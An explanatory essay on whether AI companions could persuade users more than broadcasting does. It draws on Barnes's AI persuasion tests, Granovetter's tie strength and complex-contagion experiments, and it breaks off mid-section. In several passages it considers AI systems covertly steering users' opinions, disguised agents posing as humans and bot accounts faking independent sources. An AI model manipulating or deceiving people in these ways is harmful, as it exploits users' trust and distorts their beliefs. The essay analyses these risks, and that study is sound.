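# AI companions as close contacts: does persuasion through trusted relationships work differently from broadcasting?

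## What close-tie persuasion is and how AI companions enter it

Close-tie persuasion is influence that works partly because of a personal relationship, as when a spouse, friend or sibling changes what someone believes or does. The usual contrast is with broadcast persuasion, in which a source with no personal relationship to the audience sends one message to many people, as advertisers do. Social scientists have compared the two since the 1940s. The subject expanded when AI systems became able to hold long, personal conversations, because software can now take the place of the friend, and one company can run millions of copies of it.

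In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) set out an early version of the worry, drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. She wrote that existing persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". A canvasser gets a few minutes on a doorstep, and nobody can buy millions of hours of human company. Friends and partners get far more time, and she thought they probably influence people's views much more, though she admitted that good data are hard to get. An AI system that people talk to every day does not have this limit, so it could shift opinion a great deal even if it argued no better than a human. The shift would not have to be permanent, as long as people trusted the system and came back before the effect wore off.

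She turned this into tests that could in principle be run. The "companion bot" test uses an AI persona built for a particular person, who can talk to it as much as they like. The persona passes if there is about a 50% chance that the person has an emotional bond with it after some months and wants to continue, and if it affects their opinions about as much as a "fairly charismatic and opinionated" partner would. Whoever runs the bot must also fully control which opinions it conveys. Her "assistant bot" gains similar influence without romance. It is reliably right about everyday matters that people can check, so they come to trust it over their friends on matters they can't, and they let it summarise the news for them. To pass a third, harder test, an AI system must be one that people trust above other sources even after a warning that it may be lying.

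Her probabilities were low: 30% for the companion bot, 30% for the assistant bot and 15% for the hardest test. Each is the chance that the capability becomes technically possible at least a year before AI systems can make long-range strategic plans, given something like $100 million of effort beyond general progress in machine learning. Once AI systems can plan that way, she reasoned, persuasion would be one tool among many for a system seeking power. A low probability can therefore mean that persuasion is hard, or only that it comes too late to matter separately. She called the figures "very made-up" and put the whole threat at maybe a tenth the size of standard alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

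Barnes had several reasons for doubt. Humans evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so easy tricks should be rare. Deliberate attempts at extreme manipulation, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had achieved little. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, which is evidence against the idea that media can convert people quickly. Developers would also struggle to train for lasting persuasion, since people may not later act on the beliefs they report straight after a conversation. She also thought earlier alarms about the decline of public reasoning had mostly been wrong.

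Most of these doubts concern brief contact with someone the target has no reason to trust, so they do little to weaken the argument about AI companions. But that argument depends on the premise for which she had the least data, that friends and partners persuade people much more than campaigns do. If the premise is false, a thousand hours with a chatbot is no reason to expect it to persuade someone much more than a campaign would.

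### What makes a tie close

The usual definition of tie strength comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). He described it as a combination of four things, which are the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity, the intimacy (by which he meant mutual confiding) and the services they do for each other. He guessed that the combination was roughly linear but set no weights, and thought it enough if most people could agree by intuition whether a tie was strong, weak or absent. A close tie scores high on most of the four, and a weak tie is an acquaintance who scores low.

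His paper mainly argued for the value of acquaintances. If Ann is close to both Bob and Carla, then Bob and Carla probably know each other too, so close friends tend to move in one circle and hear the same news. New information comes in through people at the edge of that circle. Among 54 people who had found a job through a contact, only about 17% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, while 28% had been seeing them once a year or less. Close ties may therefore be good for convincing someone but poor for bringing them new information.

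An AI companion fits this scheme awkwardly. It can supply unlimited time, and the user can feel strongly about it and confide in it, but the software has no secrets to share in return, and the services run almost entirely one way. A respondent in a 2026 American survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), said that the AI has no concern for its user but is "good at making me feel like it does." *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as any system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended. Companionship normally supports both partners, but under this definition the AI's share of the benefit need only appear real to the human, and the paper takes no position on whether the AI actually gets anything from the relationship. That is a sensible choice for studying persuasion,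 which happens in the human's mind.

The companion is also an exception to Granovetter's pattern about news. Because it is outside the user's circle of friends, the user could spend hours with it and confide in it, as with a close friend, and still hear things from it that no one else in the circle has heard. Being outside the circle could also make it less persuasive. Other friends often share a human friend's opinion, and some beliefs may take hold only after several sources reinforce them, a pattern researchers call complex contagion.

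### Media reach people through people

The idea that personal contacts stand between the media and the public predates Granovetter's definition. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet proposed it after following voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld then developed it in *Personal Influence* (1955), a study of about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Interviewers asked the women what had led them to change their minds recently about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, and tried to trace the people the women named.

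Opinion leaders follow the media closely and pass on what they pick up through ordinary talk. Katz and Lazarsfeld called this process the two-step flow. These leaders turned up at every social level, and a woman whom her neighbours consulted about fashion was not necessarily the one they consulted about politics.

The evidence for this idea is weaker than its fame suggests. It rests largely on people's own accounts of what influenced them, and someone may well remember the friend who recommended a coffee but forget the advertisement that came first. Friends also tend to be alike already (homophily), so two friends who end up with the same opinion may have reached it separately. Still, the model shows how an AI system could act as an opinion leader, as the assistant in Barnes's second test does when it reads everything and passes on a digest to someone who trusts it.

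### How much broadcasting achieves by itself

Any claim that close ties persuade *more* needs a figure for what strangers and advertisements achieve. The best figures come from American elections.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 49 advertisements on about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week they randomly assigned survey respondents to watch campaign advertisements or an unrelated commercial, then asked about the candidates. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 on a five-point scale and vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects were similarly small for attack and promotional advertisements, for members of both parties, and in battleground and other states. This makes it less likely that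 the small average hides a large effect on some group.

A percentage point is a difference between two percentages. If 50% of people who saw the unrelated commercial backed a candidate, an effect of 0.7 points means 50.7% of those who saw the campaign advertisement did. Opinion scales have no such natural unit, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in the sample. If the SD on that five-point scale is 1.5 points, a shift of 0.05 points is about 0.03 SD, too small to notice in any one person.

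Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact with nine of their own, covering mail, phone calls, advertising and door-to-door visits. Their best estimate of the effect on whom Americans vote for in a general election was zero. They did find an effect when campaigns contacted people long before election day and researchers measured it immediately, but it faded. They also found effects in primaries and ballot measure votes, where party labels give voters less guidance.

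Field experiments can measure a campaign's effect on everyone it tried to contact or only on the people it reached, a distinction that also matters for the evidence on friends and on AI. The assignment effect is the average over everyone on the campaign's list, including the many who never open the door. Suppose canvassers reach a quarter of their list and the assignment effect is 0.5 points. If the campaign changed no minds among the people it didn't reach, the effect on those who talked to a canvasser is four times as large, or 2 points. Both numbers are correct, but comparing one study's assignment effect with another's effect on people reached can show a fourfold difference where none exists. In the advertising experiments the two effects are nearly the same, because respondents watched the advertisement as part of the survey, whereas people at home can leave the room.

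A presidential race is about the hardest place to change a mind, so if a friend shifts someone's view of an obscure tax proposal by 5 points, comparing that with this baseline doesn't show that friends persuade better than television. Unlike broadcasters, canvassers talk with one person at a time, often face to face, but they have no relationship with that person. Kalla and Broockman's near-zero result therefore suggests that a human conversation is not enough by itself, at least in general elections, and that if close ties are special, the history between the two people must be part of the reason.

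Small effects can still add up. An advertisement that moves 0.7% of ten million viewers moves 70,000 people, and friends who were ten times as persuasive would have to talk to a million people to match it. Until recently, persuaders had to choose between the reach of broadcasting and the possibly stronger influence of personal relationships, and Barnes feared that AI companions would offer both.

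### Three positions an AI system can occupy

People sometimes discuss "AI friends" as if they were one thing, but three cases need separate treatment.

An open companion is a system that someone uses for company while knowing it is software. Replika and Character.AI, two apps built around personas, are the familiar examples. The user comes for a relationship, and the developer may profit from prolonging it.

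A general assistant can become a confidant without anyone planning it. A user might ask ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet, later with a difficult email to a sister, and eventually ask about the sister herself. The user's trust may rest on useful past answers as well as affection, as in Barnes's assistant test. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues have since tested in a randomised trial how much a system's manner can speed up the bond.

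A disguised agent is an AI system that its contact believes is human. It might pose as an online friend, a suitor or a fellow forum member. It can draw on the trust people extend to other humans, including the assumption that a friend has a life and a reputation to lose, but it risks losing that trust if discovered. Surveys can't count these relationships directly, because people who are deceived don't know they are in one.

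### How many people use AI for company

Figures for the two open cases vary widely with the question asked. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published new research on 24 November 2026. Its *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 81% of 11–17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, against 64% of adults. Among users aged 8–17, 9% had used one for company or someone to talk to. The share of all children that age is lower, since some don't use chatbots.

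Gallup got a much higher number than Ofcom from an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion. The two surveys covered different ages and countries and asked different questions, so the gap is not evidence of a trend. Few of these relationships look intense. In most countries the most common rating for the AI companionship was medium, and respondents felt that their in-person friendships were their strongest.

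In the American survey from May 2026 quoted earlier, 27% of adult internet users counted as "AI companion users", but the definition was broad. It included anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the most common of which was entertainment. The group can be narrowed using the detailed results in the tables to *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026). Multiplying the percentage of companion users who gave each answer by 27% gives a rough share of all adult internet users.

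| Answer | Among "companion users" | Among all adult internet users (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to entertain themselves | 66% | 18% |
| Asked for advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Consider the AI a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Used AI for companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Say it has become "somewhat like a friend or confidante" | 17% | 5% |
| Used AI for romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

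The two rows about friendship come from the same 1,000 people. When the pollsters asked whether AI was a friend, 31% agreed. When they offered "just a tool" and "mostly a tool" with some friendly conversation as alternatives, 17% chose the friend or confidante. The share of people who call AI a friend therefore depends a good deal on which other answers the pollsters offered.

Even the 27% may be too high. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a separate poll from the same centre, in which 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% use chatbots at all. The weekly figure should be the smaller of the two, so the two organisations are either reaching different people or asking about different things.

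Dedicated companion apps account for little of this use. Of the American companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% Google's Gemini, against 8% for Character.AI, and only 1% used Character.AI most. The comparison is imperfect because the question covered use for any purpose and did not list Replika as an option, but only 2% chose "other", which suggests that few relied on unlisted apps. Companion apps still have many users. Character.AI, Replika and the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce each have millions of active users, according to Knox and colleagues. Among American adults, though, the typical AI confidant is probably a general assistant, so a rule that covered only products sold as companions would probably miss most AI confidants.

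Barnes's five-year scenarios end about now. In the pessimistic one, nearly all teenagers had tried a romantic chatbot and 30% of young single people talked to one regularly. In the optimistic one, perhaps 5% of the population used them. Roughly 2% of American adults use chatbots romantically, which is below even her optimistic guess. Asking a chatbot for personal advice is several times as common, so her assistant bot looks like the better forecast of how people would let AI into their private lives.

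Better counts would have to come from the companies, which hold the conversation logs. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) recommends that Britain's AI Security Institute ask the makers of general-purpose models what percentage of their usage is parasocial, with users who have formed a one-sided bond with the system.

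## Does a belief need several sources to spread?

An AI companion can talk with someone every day for years, but it remains a single source. How much that limits it depends on how beliefs spread. If each conversation has its own chance of changing a person's mind, thousands of conversations give the companion a large advantage over an advertisement. If people change their minds only after hearing the same thing from several contacts, the companion may fail to persuade them by itself, however often it repeats the point. Researchers have modeled both possibilities and compared them in experiments on as many as 2.5 million people.

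### Two models of spread

The older model, simple contagion, comes from the study of disease. Each exposure to someone who has already adopted a belief or behaviour has the same chance p of passing it on, whatever happened at earlier exposures. The chance of resisting k exposures is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of having adopted after k exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Colds and plain news spread roughly like this. Someone who hears the football score from one colleague doesn't wait for another to confirm it before telling people.

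In a threshold model, a person's chance of adopting something is zero until enough distinct contacts have adopted it, and then it jumps to one. Damon Centola and Michael Macy, in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), used the term complex contagion for anything that needs at least two sources to spread. They counted sources rather than exposures, so a friend who recommends the same diet ten times is still one source.

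Suppose a close friend has a 30% chance of persuading someone at each exposure and an acquaintance has a 10% chance. Under simple contagion, k acquaintances match the friend when 1 − 0.9^k = 0.3, which gives k = ln 0.7 / ln 0.9, or about 3.4. Three acquaintances are therefore slightly less likely than the friend to persuade the person, and four are slightly more likely. If the person needs two sources, however, the friend alone cannot persuade them, but any two acquaintances will.

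| Contacts who have adopted | Chance of adoption under simple contagion | Result if two sources are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One acquaintance, one exposure | 10% | No adoption |
| One close friend, one exposure | 30% | No adoption |
| Two acquaintances, one exposure each | 19% | Adoption |
| Four acquaintances, one exposure each | 34% | Adoption |
| One close friend, ten exposures | 97% | No adoption |

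The last row matters most for AI companions because they can easily repeat themselves. The 97% is probably too high even if there is no threshold. The formula gives the tenth conversation the same chance of success as the first, but someone who has rejected an argument nine times is likely to be harder to persuade than average. A companion could do better by changing the argument each time, as a human friend might.

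Centola and Macy gave four reasons why people might wait for a second source. Some things, such as a strike or a new communication technology, are worthwhile only if others take part too. A surprising story becomes more credible when different people tell it, since they are less likely to have all made it up. Once several friends have got an odd haircut or joined a protest, doing the same looks more legitimate and carries less risk of ridicule. Finally, people in a crowd can excite one another.

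### When one close tie is enough

So far the threshold model gives a spouse and a neighbour equal influence, which is implausible. The obvious fix is to weight each tie, so that a person adopts a belief once the combined weight of the contacts who hold it reaches the threshold.

Centola and Macy tried a version in which a close friend has weight 1 and an acquaintance 0.5. If the threshold is 1, one friend or two acquaintances are enough. If the threshold is 2, it takes two friends, four acquaintances, or one friend and two acquaintances. One close tie is enough only if its weight is at least equal to the threshold. The same rumour can therefore be a simple contagion among friends and a complex one among acquaintances.

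They chose the two-to-one ratio for convenience and did not base it on measurements. In the model's terms, Barnes's premise that friends and partners persuade people much more than campaigns do is a claim about weights. Testing that claim requires experiments on tie strength, because the model can't show whether it is true.

The effect of one contact may also depend on how many other contacts a person has. For a rumour, perhaps only the number of people who repeat it matters. For a social norm, such as not dropping litter, people who ignore the norm discourage others from following it, so the threshold is better expressed as a share of contacts. With a threshold of one quarter, someone with four contacts needs one adopter among them and someone with twelve needs three. In *Complex contagions*, a later review chapter, Centola argues that very well-connected people are often slow to take up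 anything controversial because they can see too many others who haven't.

The same arithmetic suggests that an AI companion would most easily persuade isolated people, because it makes up a larger share of their regular contacts. For someone with three other regular contacts, it would be a quarter of the total. This assumes that users count the companion as a contact, and those who want to know what other people will accept may not.

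A highly influential source still has limited power to start a wider spread. Centola and Macy gave a minority of people in their simulations enough influence to convert any contact on their own, and reduced everyone else's influence to keep the average constant. Complex contagions spread no better. The influential people's contacts all adopted, but these contacts were ordinary people with reduced influence, so it took three of them to persuade someone whom two could have persuaded before.

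### Why one distant friend carries news but not a new habit

Granovetter wrote that "whatever is to be diffused", not just news about jobs, travels further through weak ties, such as those between acquaintances. Centola and Macy set out to show that this claim was too broad.

They started with people arranged in a ring, where everyone knows the two nearest people on each side. Number the people 1 to 16, and suppose that 1 and 2 have adopted a behaviour with a threshold of two. Person 3 knows both of them and adopts. Person 4 knows 2 and 3 and adopts next, and so the behaviour spreads round the ring in both directions.

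If person 2 also has a friend on the far side, person 10, news reaches 10 in one step and spreads outwards from there, so a single long tie saves many steps. The tie doesn't help the behaviour spread, because 10 has only one contact who has adopted it.

A second long tie, from 1 to 10, would persuade 10, but the behaviour would then stop spreading again because everyone near 10 would know only one adopter. Spreading further requires a third tie, such as one from 2 to 11. Person 11 would then know two adopters, 2 and 10, and would adopt too. With two adopters side by side, the behaviour could continue to spread as it did at the start.

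Centola and Macy call the number of these parallel ties the width of the bridge. For a threshold of *a*, the first person on the far side needs *a* ties. The next person needs only *a* − 1, because the first now counts as a source, and so on down to one. The minimum width is the sum of these numbers, *a*(*a* + 1)/2. News has a threshold of one and needs only one tie, while behaviours with thresholds of two, three and four need three, six and ten.

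Chance acquaintances rarely line up that way. If people drop local friends to make room for distant ones, they also weaken the local route that already works. Each neighbourhood in this ring is connected to the next by exactly three ties, the minimum for a threshold of two. Without the tie between 5 and 6, a behaviour spreading from lower-numbered people stops at 5, because 6 and 7 each know only one adopter.

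Larger simulations gave similar results. On a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each, Centola and Macy replaced a growing share of the local ties with random ones. A moderate amount of this sped up a behaviour with a threshold of two, because the grid had more local ties than the behaviour needed and some of the random ties happened to form useful shortcuts. But once about 10% of the ties were random, the behaviour stopped spreading. For a threshold of three, the limit was about 3%. Every run reached either at least 99% of the population or less than 1%.

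All this was theory, and they said that they knew of no study that had directly tested whether complex contagions need wide bridges.

### A little random adoption changes the answer

The argument depends on a strict threshold, in which one adopting contact never persuades anybody. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) relaxed this slightly and got the opposite result. In its model, someone with two adopting contacts always adopts, and someone with only one adopts with a small probability q at each step.

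They compared the original ring with one in which people know only their immediate neighbours plus, on average, two people picked at random. A behaviour with a strict threshold of two doesn't spread through the whole rewired ring. If people sometimes adopt by chance with fewer than two adopting contacts, the behaviour spreads slowly from neighbour to neighbour, leaving an unbroken run of adopters. These adopters all have random ties, and once the run is long enough, two of those ties probably lead to the same distant person, who then adopts for certain and starts a new run.

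This happens surprisingly soon, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. In a ring of n people, the run only has to be a little longer than √n, or a few thousand people in a ring of a million.

The time to reach everyone on the clustered ring grows in proportion to n. For the rewired ring, Eckles and colleagues proved an upper limit on this time that, for a given q, grows only slightly faster than √n. In a population 100 times larger, the behaviour takes about 100 times as long to cover the clustered ring, while the limit for the rewired ring is a little more than 10 times as high. Long ties therefore spread the behaviour faster in a large population as long as q is well above 1/√n, which is one in a thousand for a million people.

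They also simulated spread on real social networks, including those of villages in China, India and Uganda and Facebook friendships at American colleges. With q set at 5%, replacing a tenth of the ties with random ones shortened the average time to reach 90% of people in every set of networks. Adding random ties also worked better than adding ties between people who already had a friend in common. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more random ties worked better than adding 25% more ties between friends of friends.

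Centola and Macy had also tried thresholds with some randomness and found that long ties still hindered spread. The models differ in what happens after adoption. In Centola and Macy's, people reconsidered at every step, so someone who had adopted because of a single contact was likely to drop out before recruiting anyone. Eckles and colleagues' result depends on adoption being fairly permanent. That is reasonable for an expensive purchase but less obviously so for an opinion, given how quickly the effects of campaign contact faded in the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled.

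Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, treat the need for several sources as a matter of degree. Their model sets the basic probability of adoption separately from the strength of social reinforcement. Clustered networks provide reinforcement and random networks provide reach, so neither kind is better for every behaviour.

Both sides agree that two sources persuade better than one, but they disagree about how fast something spreads through a population. For a person alone with an AI companion, the important number is q, the chance that a single source is enough. Eckles and colleagues point out that studies of social contagion, including those cited in favour of complex contagion, generally find that q is well above zero. The strict threshold therefore describes real people poorly, though it is useful for explaining bridges.

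### The health forum

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the theoretical paper's prediction about networks on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each person created an anonymous profile and was assigned six or eight other participants as "health buddies", whom they couldn't choose, contact or identify. The behaviour was registering for a health forum that nobody outside the experiment could see or join. When a participant registered, their buddies got an email inviting them to do the same.

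Centola randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered kind, a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies. In the random kind, everyone had the same number of buddies, but those buddies were scattered. He ran six pairs of networks, each network with 98 to 144 people, for three weeks each.

Registration reached an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A simple contagion should have spread better in the random networks, because fewer emails would go to people who had already received one. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one. A third email increased the likelihood by a smaller amount, and further emails had no detectable effect, perhaps because so few people received that many.

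People who received more emails before registering also showed more commitment to the forum. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email ever came back, compared with over 30% after two and 40% after three.

Centola randomised the networks, which makes the comparison between them convincing. The findings about individuals are weaker because he didn't randomise the number of emails each person got. Each additional buddy who registered also brought another email, so the experiment doesn't show whether people responded to a second person or a second reminder. This matters for AI companions because a companion can supply any number of reminders.

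Registering for a free website is easy. Centola expected people to need more reinforcement before doing something harder or riskier, such as dieting or getting vaccinated. He may be right, but his experiment didn't test this.

### Bots on Twitter

Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, tried to separate the effect of multiple sources from the effect of repeated exposure. Students at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 Twitter bots with invented personalities and locations in the San Francisco Bay Area. The bots looked human at a glance and gained about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several bots. In November and early December 2014, the bots worked together to promote eight new hashtags, including one encouraging flu vaccination and one spreading a rumour that the artist Banksy was in San Francisco.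 The researchers recorded who retweeted the messages and which bots had exposed each person to them beforehand.

They then fitted two models to the data. In the simple model, the chance of retweeting depended on the total number of exposures, while in the complex model it depended on the number of distinct bots, rising slowly at first and then steeply near a threshold. Because the researchers could not know which tweets a user saw, they repeated the comparison for many assumed values of the chance of seeing any given tweet. They scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The complex model scored better for every assumed value, usually by far more than the ten points that statisticians conventionally treat as very strong evidence.

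The simple model predicted too little retweeting after a few exposures and too much after many. Repeated exposure therefore had less effect than it would have if every tweet had the same chance of prompting a retweet, regardless of earlier exposures. This supports the earlier doubt about the friend who makes the same case ten times. The result may not apply to conversation, though, since people may ignore a repeated hashtag simply because it is old.

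Another weakness of the experiment is that users decided how many bots to follow, although the researchers controlled what the bots posted. People who follow back four strangers may use Twitter more, or retweet more readily, than people who follow back one. Differences in how visible messages are give another reason for caution. In *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, Hodas and Lerman (2014) compared responses to repeated exposure on Twitter and on the news-sharing site Digg, and found that a message's position on the screen strongly affected whether people passed it on. After they accounted for visibility, the pattern looked much simpler. Mønsted and colleagues did allow for missed tweets, but they used one probability for all users and all tweets.

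### A coupon sent through a whole country

The best evidence comes from *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025), which used call and text records to map a network of 48 million mobile phone users. In a marketing campaign for a mobile data product, some customers were encouraged to share a coupon with people they knew. The researchers randomised whether a person had one or two friends who received this encouragement, then checked whether that person redeemed a voucher within seven days. The analysis covered about 2.5 million people.

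Having one friend who had taken up the offer raised a person's chance of doing so by about 1 percentage point. Under simple contagion, where each friend's influence is independent, two friends would raise it by 1 − 0.99², or about 2 points. Lee and colleagues found an increase of about 6 points, roughly three times as large. The estimate for two friends is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 8 points, but even the bottom of that range is well above 2.

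These are the effects of having friends who took up the offer. Most customers the campaign encouraged did not take it up, so the effects of simply having encouraged friends are far smaller. In one version of the analysis, having one encouraged friend raised adoption by 0.07 points and having two raised it by 0.40. To derive the larger figures, Lee and colleagues had to assume that encouraging a person's friends affected that person only through the friends who adopted. If some encouraged customers talked about the coupon without using it, that assumption would fail and the larger figures would be somewhat too high.

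The trial is important because it is the only one of the thirteen studies in the researchers' own comparison table that randomised the number of sources among people who knew each other. But like the health forum study, it didn't test one friend bringing up the offer twice.

Even strong reinforcement makes little difference if people seldom have two friends who have adopted, as is the case when something is new. Only 2.2% of the people connected to the chosen customers were connected to both members of a pair. If each of the two friends independently has a 10% chance of adopting, both adopt 1% of the time. Lee and colleagues concluded that, in most circumstances, a marketer would gain little from targeting pairs of friends. Their simulations also showed that a behaviour with real social reinforcement can follow the same growth curve as an ordinary epidemic, so the curve alone isn't enough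 to tell the two kinds of contagion apart.

| Experiment | What people did | What varied at random | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health forum (Centola) | Registered for a website | Shape of the network | 54% adopted in clustered networks, 38% in random ones |
| Twitter bots (Mønsted and colleagues) | Retweeted a hashtag | Nothing, although the researchers controlled the messages | Number of sources fitted the data better than number of exposures |
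| Coupon (Lee and colleagues) | Redeemed a voucher for mobile data | Whether one or two friends received encouragement | About 1 point with one adopting friend, 6 points with two |

### Several sources are not the same as close ones

Complex contagion concerns how many sources a person has, and those sources need not be close, so these experiments are not evidence that close relationships are especially persuasive. Centola's health buddies were strangers who couldn't talk to each other, and the Twitter accounts were bots, yet reinforcement appeared in both cases. Simple contagion can also happen through a very close tie, as when a wife persuades her husband to take up running with no help from anyone else.

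People confuse the strength of a tie with the number of sources because close ties cluster, as Granovetter observed. A habit that reaches a circle of close friends soon reaches each member through several others, whereas acquaintances tend to be scattered and to influence a person one at a time. Centola therefore describes wide bridges, in which several ties connect two groups, as typically made of strong ties. When someone joins a protest after three close friends have joined, an observer can't tell whether the closeness of the friendships or the number of friends made the difference.

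The coupon trial has a milder version of the same problem. People were influenced more by friends with whom they had more contacts in common. Those contacts could have passed on the coupon themselves, but Lee and colleagues calculated that this effect was much too small to explain the result, which they attributed to stronger ties between such friends. Centola also expected that affection between health buddies would have strengthened his results, but his design ruled out affection.

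The user may feel very close to an AI companion, but it isn't part of a circle of friends who could back up what it says. The evidence for complex contagion therefore doesn't support the idea that a companion would be unusually persuasive. If anything, it counts against the idea, because a companion lacks the reinforcement from other contacts that these experiments found to matter. The experiments left out the closeness that a companion does have.

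### From behaviour to belief

The three experiments measured whether people registered, retweeted or redeemed a voucher, not what they believed. A person can retweet a rumour about Banksy without believing it. Some authors still apply the theory to beliefs. *Complex Contagion of Doubt*, an essay on vaccination, argues that a single piece of anti-vaccine propaganda doesn't change what people believe and that it takes several peers to convince them. This is plausible, but these experiments can't establish it.

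Holding a belief is different from expressing it publicly, as a well-known case from Facebook shows. In March 2013, while the US Supreme Court was hearing two cases on same-sex marriage, nearly three million people changed their profile picture to a red and pink equals sign within a week. As Centola recounts, the Facebook researchers Bogdan State and Lada Adamic found that people typically did this only after seeing several friends do it, whereas a popular photo on average spread after a single contact. Both actions took a few clicks, but State and Adamic thought people needed more contacts for the equals sign because it could start a quarrel with friends who disagreed. Most of the people who displayed it presumably supported same-sex marriage already, so seeing several friends do it probably made them willing to say so in public rather than changing their belief.

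Fink, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Investigating the Observability of Complex Contagion in Empirical Social Networks*, likewise describe complex contagion as a theory about ideas and behaviours that carry personal or social risk. Changing one's mind in a private conversation with a chatbot carries very little risk. Centola and Macy give four reasons why people wait for several sources. Coordination and crowd excitement hardly apply in such a conversation, and legitimacy matters much less until the user tells somebody, but credibility still applies.

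Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how credibility adds up. Suppose someone thinks a rumour has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose each acquaintance is three times as likely to repeat the rumour if it is true as if it is false. Each acquaintance who repeats it then triples the odds, so one raises the probability to 25%, two to 50% and three to 75%.

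If this person passes on any rumour they think is at least as likely as not to be true, their behaviour has a threshold of two sources. Their belief has no such threshold, because the first acquaintance already raised it from 10% to 25%, but an observer would not have seen this change. An experiment that records only actions can therefore find a threshold even where each source changes people's minds a little.

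In the same calculation, a trusted friend who is nine times as likely to repeat the rumour if it is true as if it is false raises the person's belief from 10% to 50% at once, and so has the same weight as exactly two acquaintances. By this reasoning, a source's weight depends on how reliable people think it is. Affection adds weight only so far as it makes someone seem reliable. Barnes's assistant bot, which earns trust by being right about everyday matters, would gain weight in this way.

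Psychologists have found that repetition by itself makes statements seem truer, which they call the illusory truth effect. The calculation leaves this effect out, because it counts a source's claim only the first time. It also leaves out that people have reasons other than accuracy for agreeing with those they love.

Some field evidence suggests that knowledge and attitudes can spread between people, as behaviour does. Airoldi and Christakis (2024) tested a health programme among 24,702 people in Honduran villages and tracked their knowledge, attitudes and health practices. Giving the programme to people whom other villagers had named as friends improved its adoption and spread compared with choosing people at random. This result helps in deciding whom to start with, but it doesn't show how many sources a villager needed before changing an attitude.

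Even a strict threshold wouldn't make a lone companion harmless. Many of its users will already have heard a claim from somebody else, so the companion only has to be the last source they need. For the same reason, an experiment in which one message shifts opinion doesn't disprove thresholds, because some participants may have needed only one more source before the experiment began.

The Bayesian sum is valid only if the sources are independent. Two friends who read the same post provide little more evidence than one. A chatbot may have learned a claim from the same posts that misled a user's friend, and the user usually has no way to find out. Someone who treats the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation will then count the same evidence twice. A group of AI accounts posing as separate people could exploit this mistake.

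## Do close friends and partners change minds more than others do?

People generally come to think and act like those close to them, but this alone doesn't confirm Barnes's premise about friends and partners. They would do so even if nobody influenced anybody, because people pick friends who are already like them, and friends then tend to live near the same shops and follow the same news.

### Why resemblance is weak evidence

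The best-known dispute about this concerns body weight. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler (2007) studied about 12,000 people who had repeated medical examinations in Framingham, Massachusetts, over 32 years. A person's chance of becoming obese was 57% higher if a friend became obese in the same period, and 37% higher if a spouse did. Christakis and Fowler concluded that obesity spreads through social ties.

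In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) use a question parents ask to show why it is hard to tell whether friends influence each other: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump after Joey because Joey's example inspired him. But they might have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because both love roller-coasters, which appeal to the same sort of thrill-seeker. Or both might have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapsed in November 1940, when jumping was safer than staying. An onlooker would see the same two people jump in every case, but holding Joey back would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example was the cause.

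Friends' weights can also change together without one friend influencing the other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose injuries also change their weight. Someone who knows about the friendship but not the injuries could easily think that one student's weight had affected the other's.

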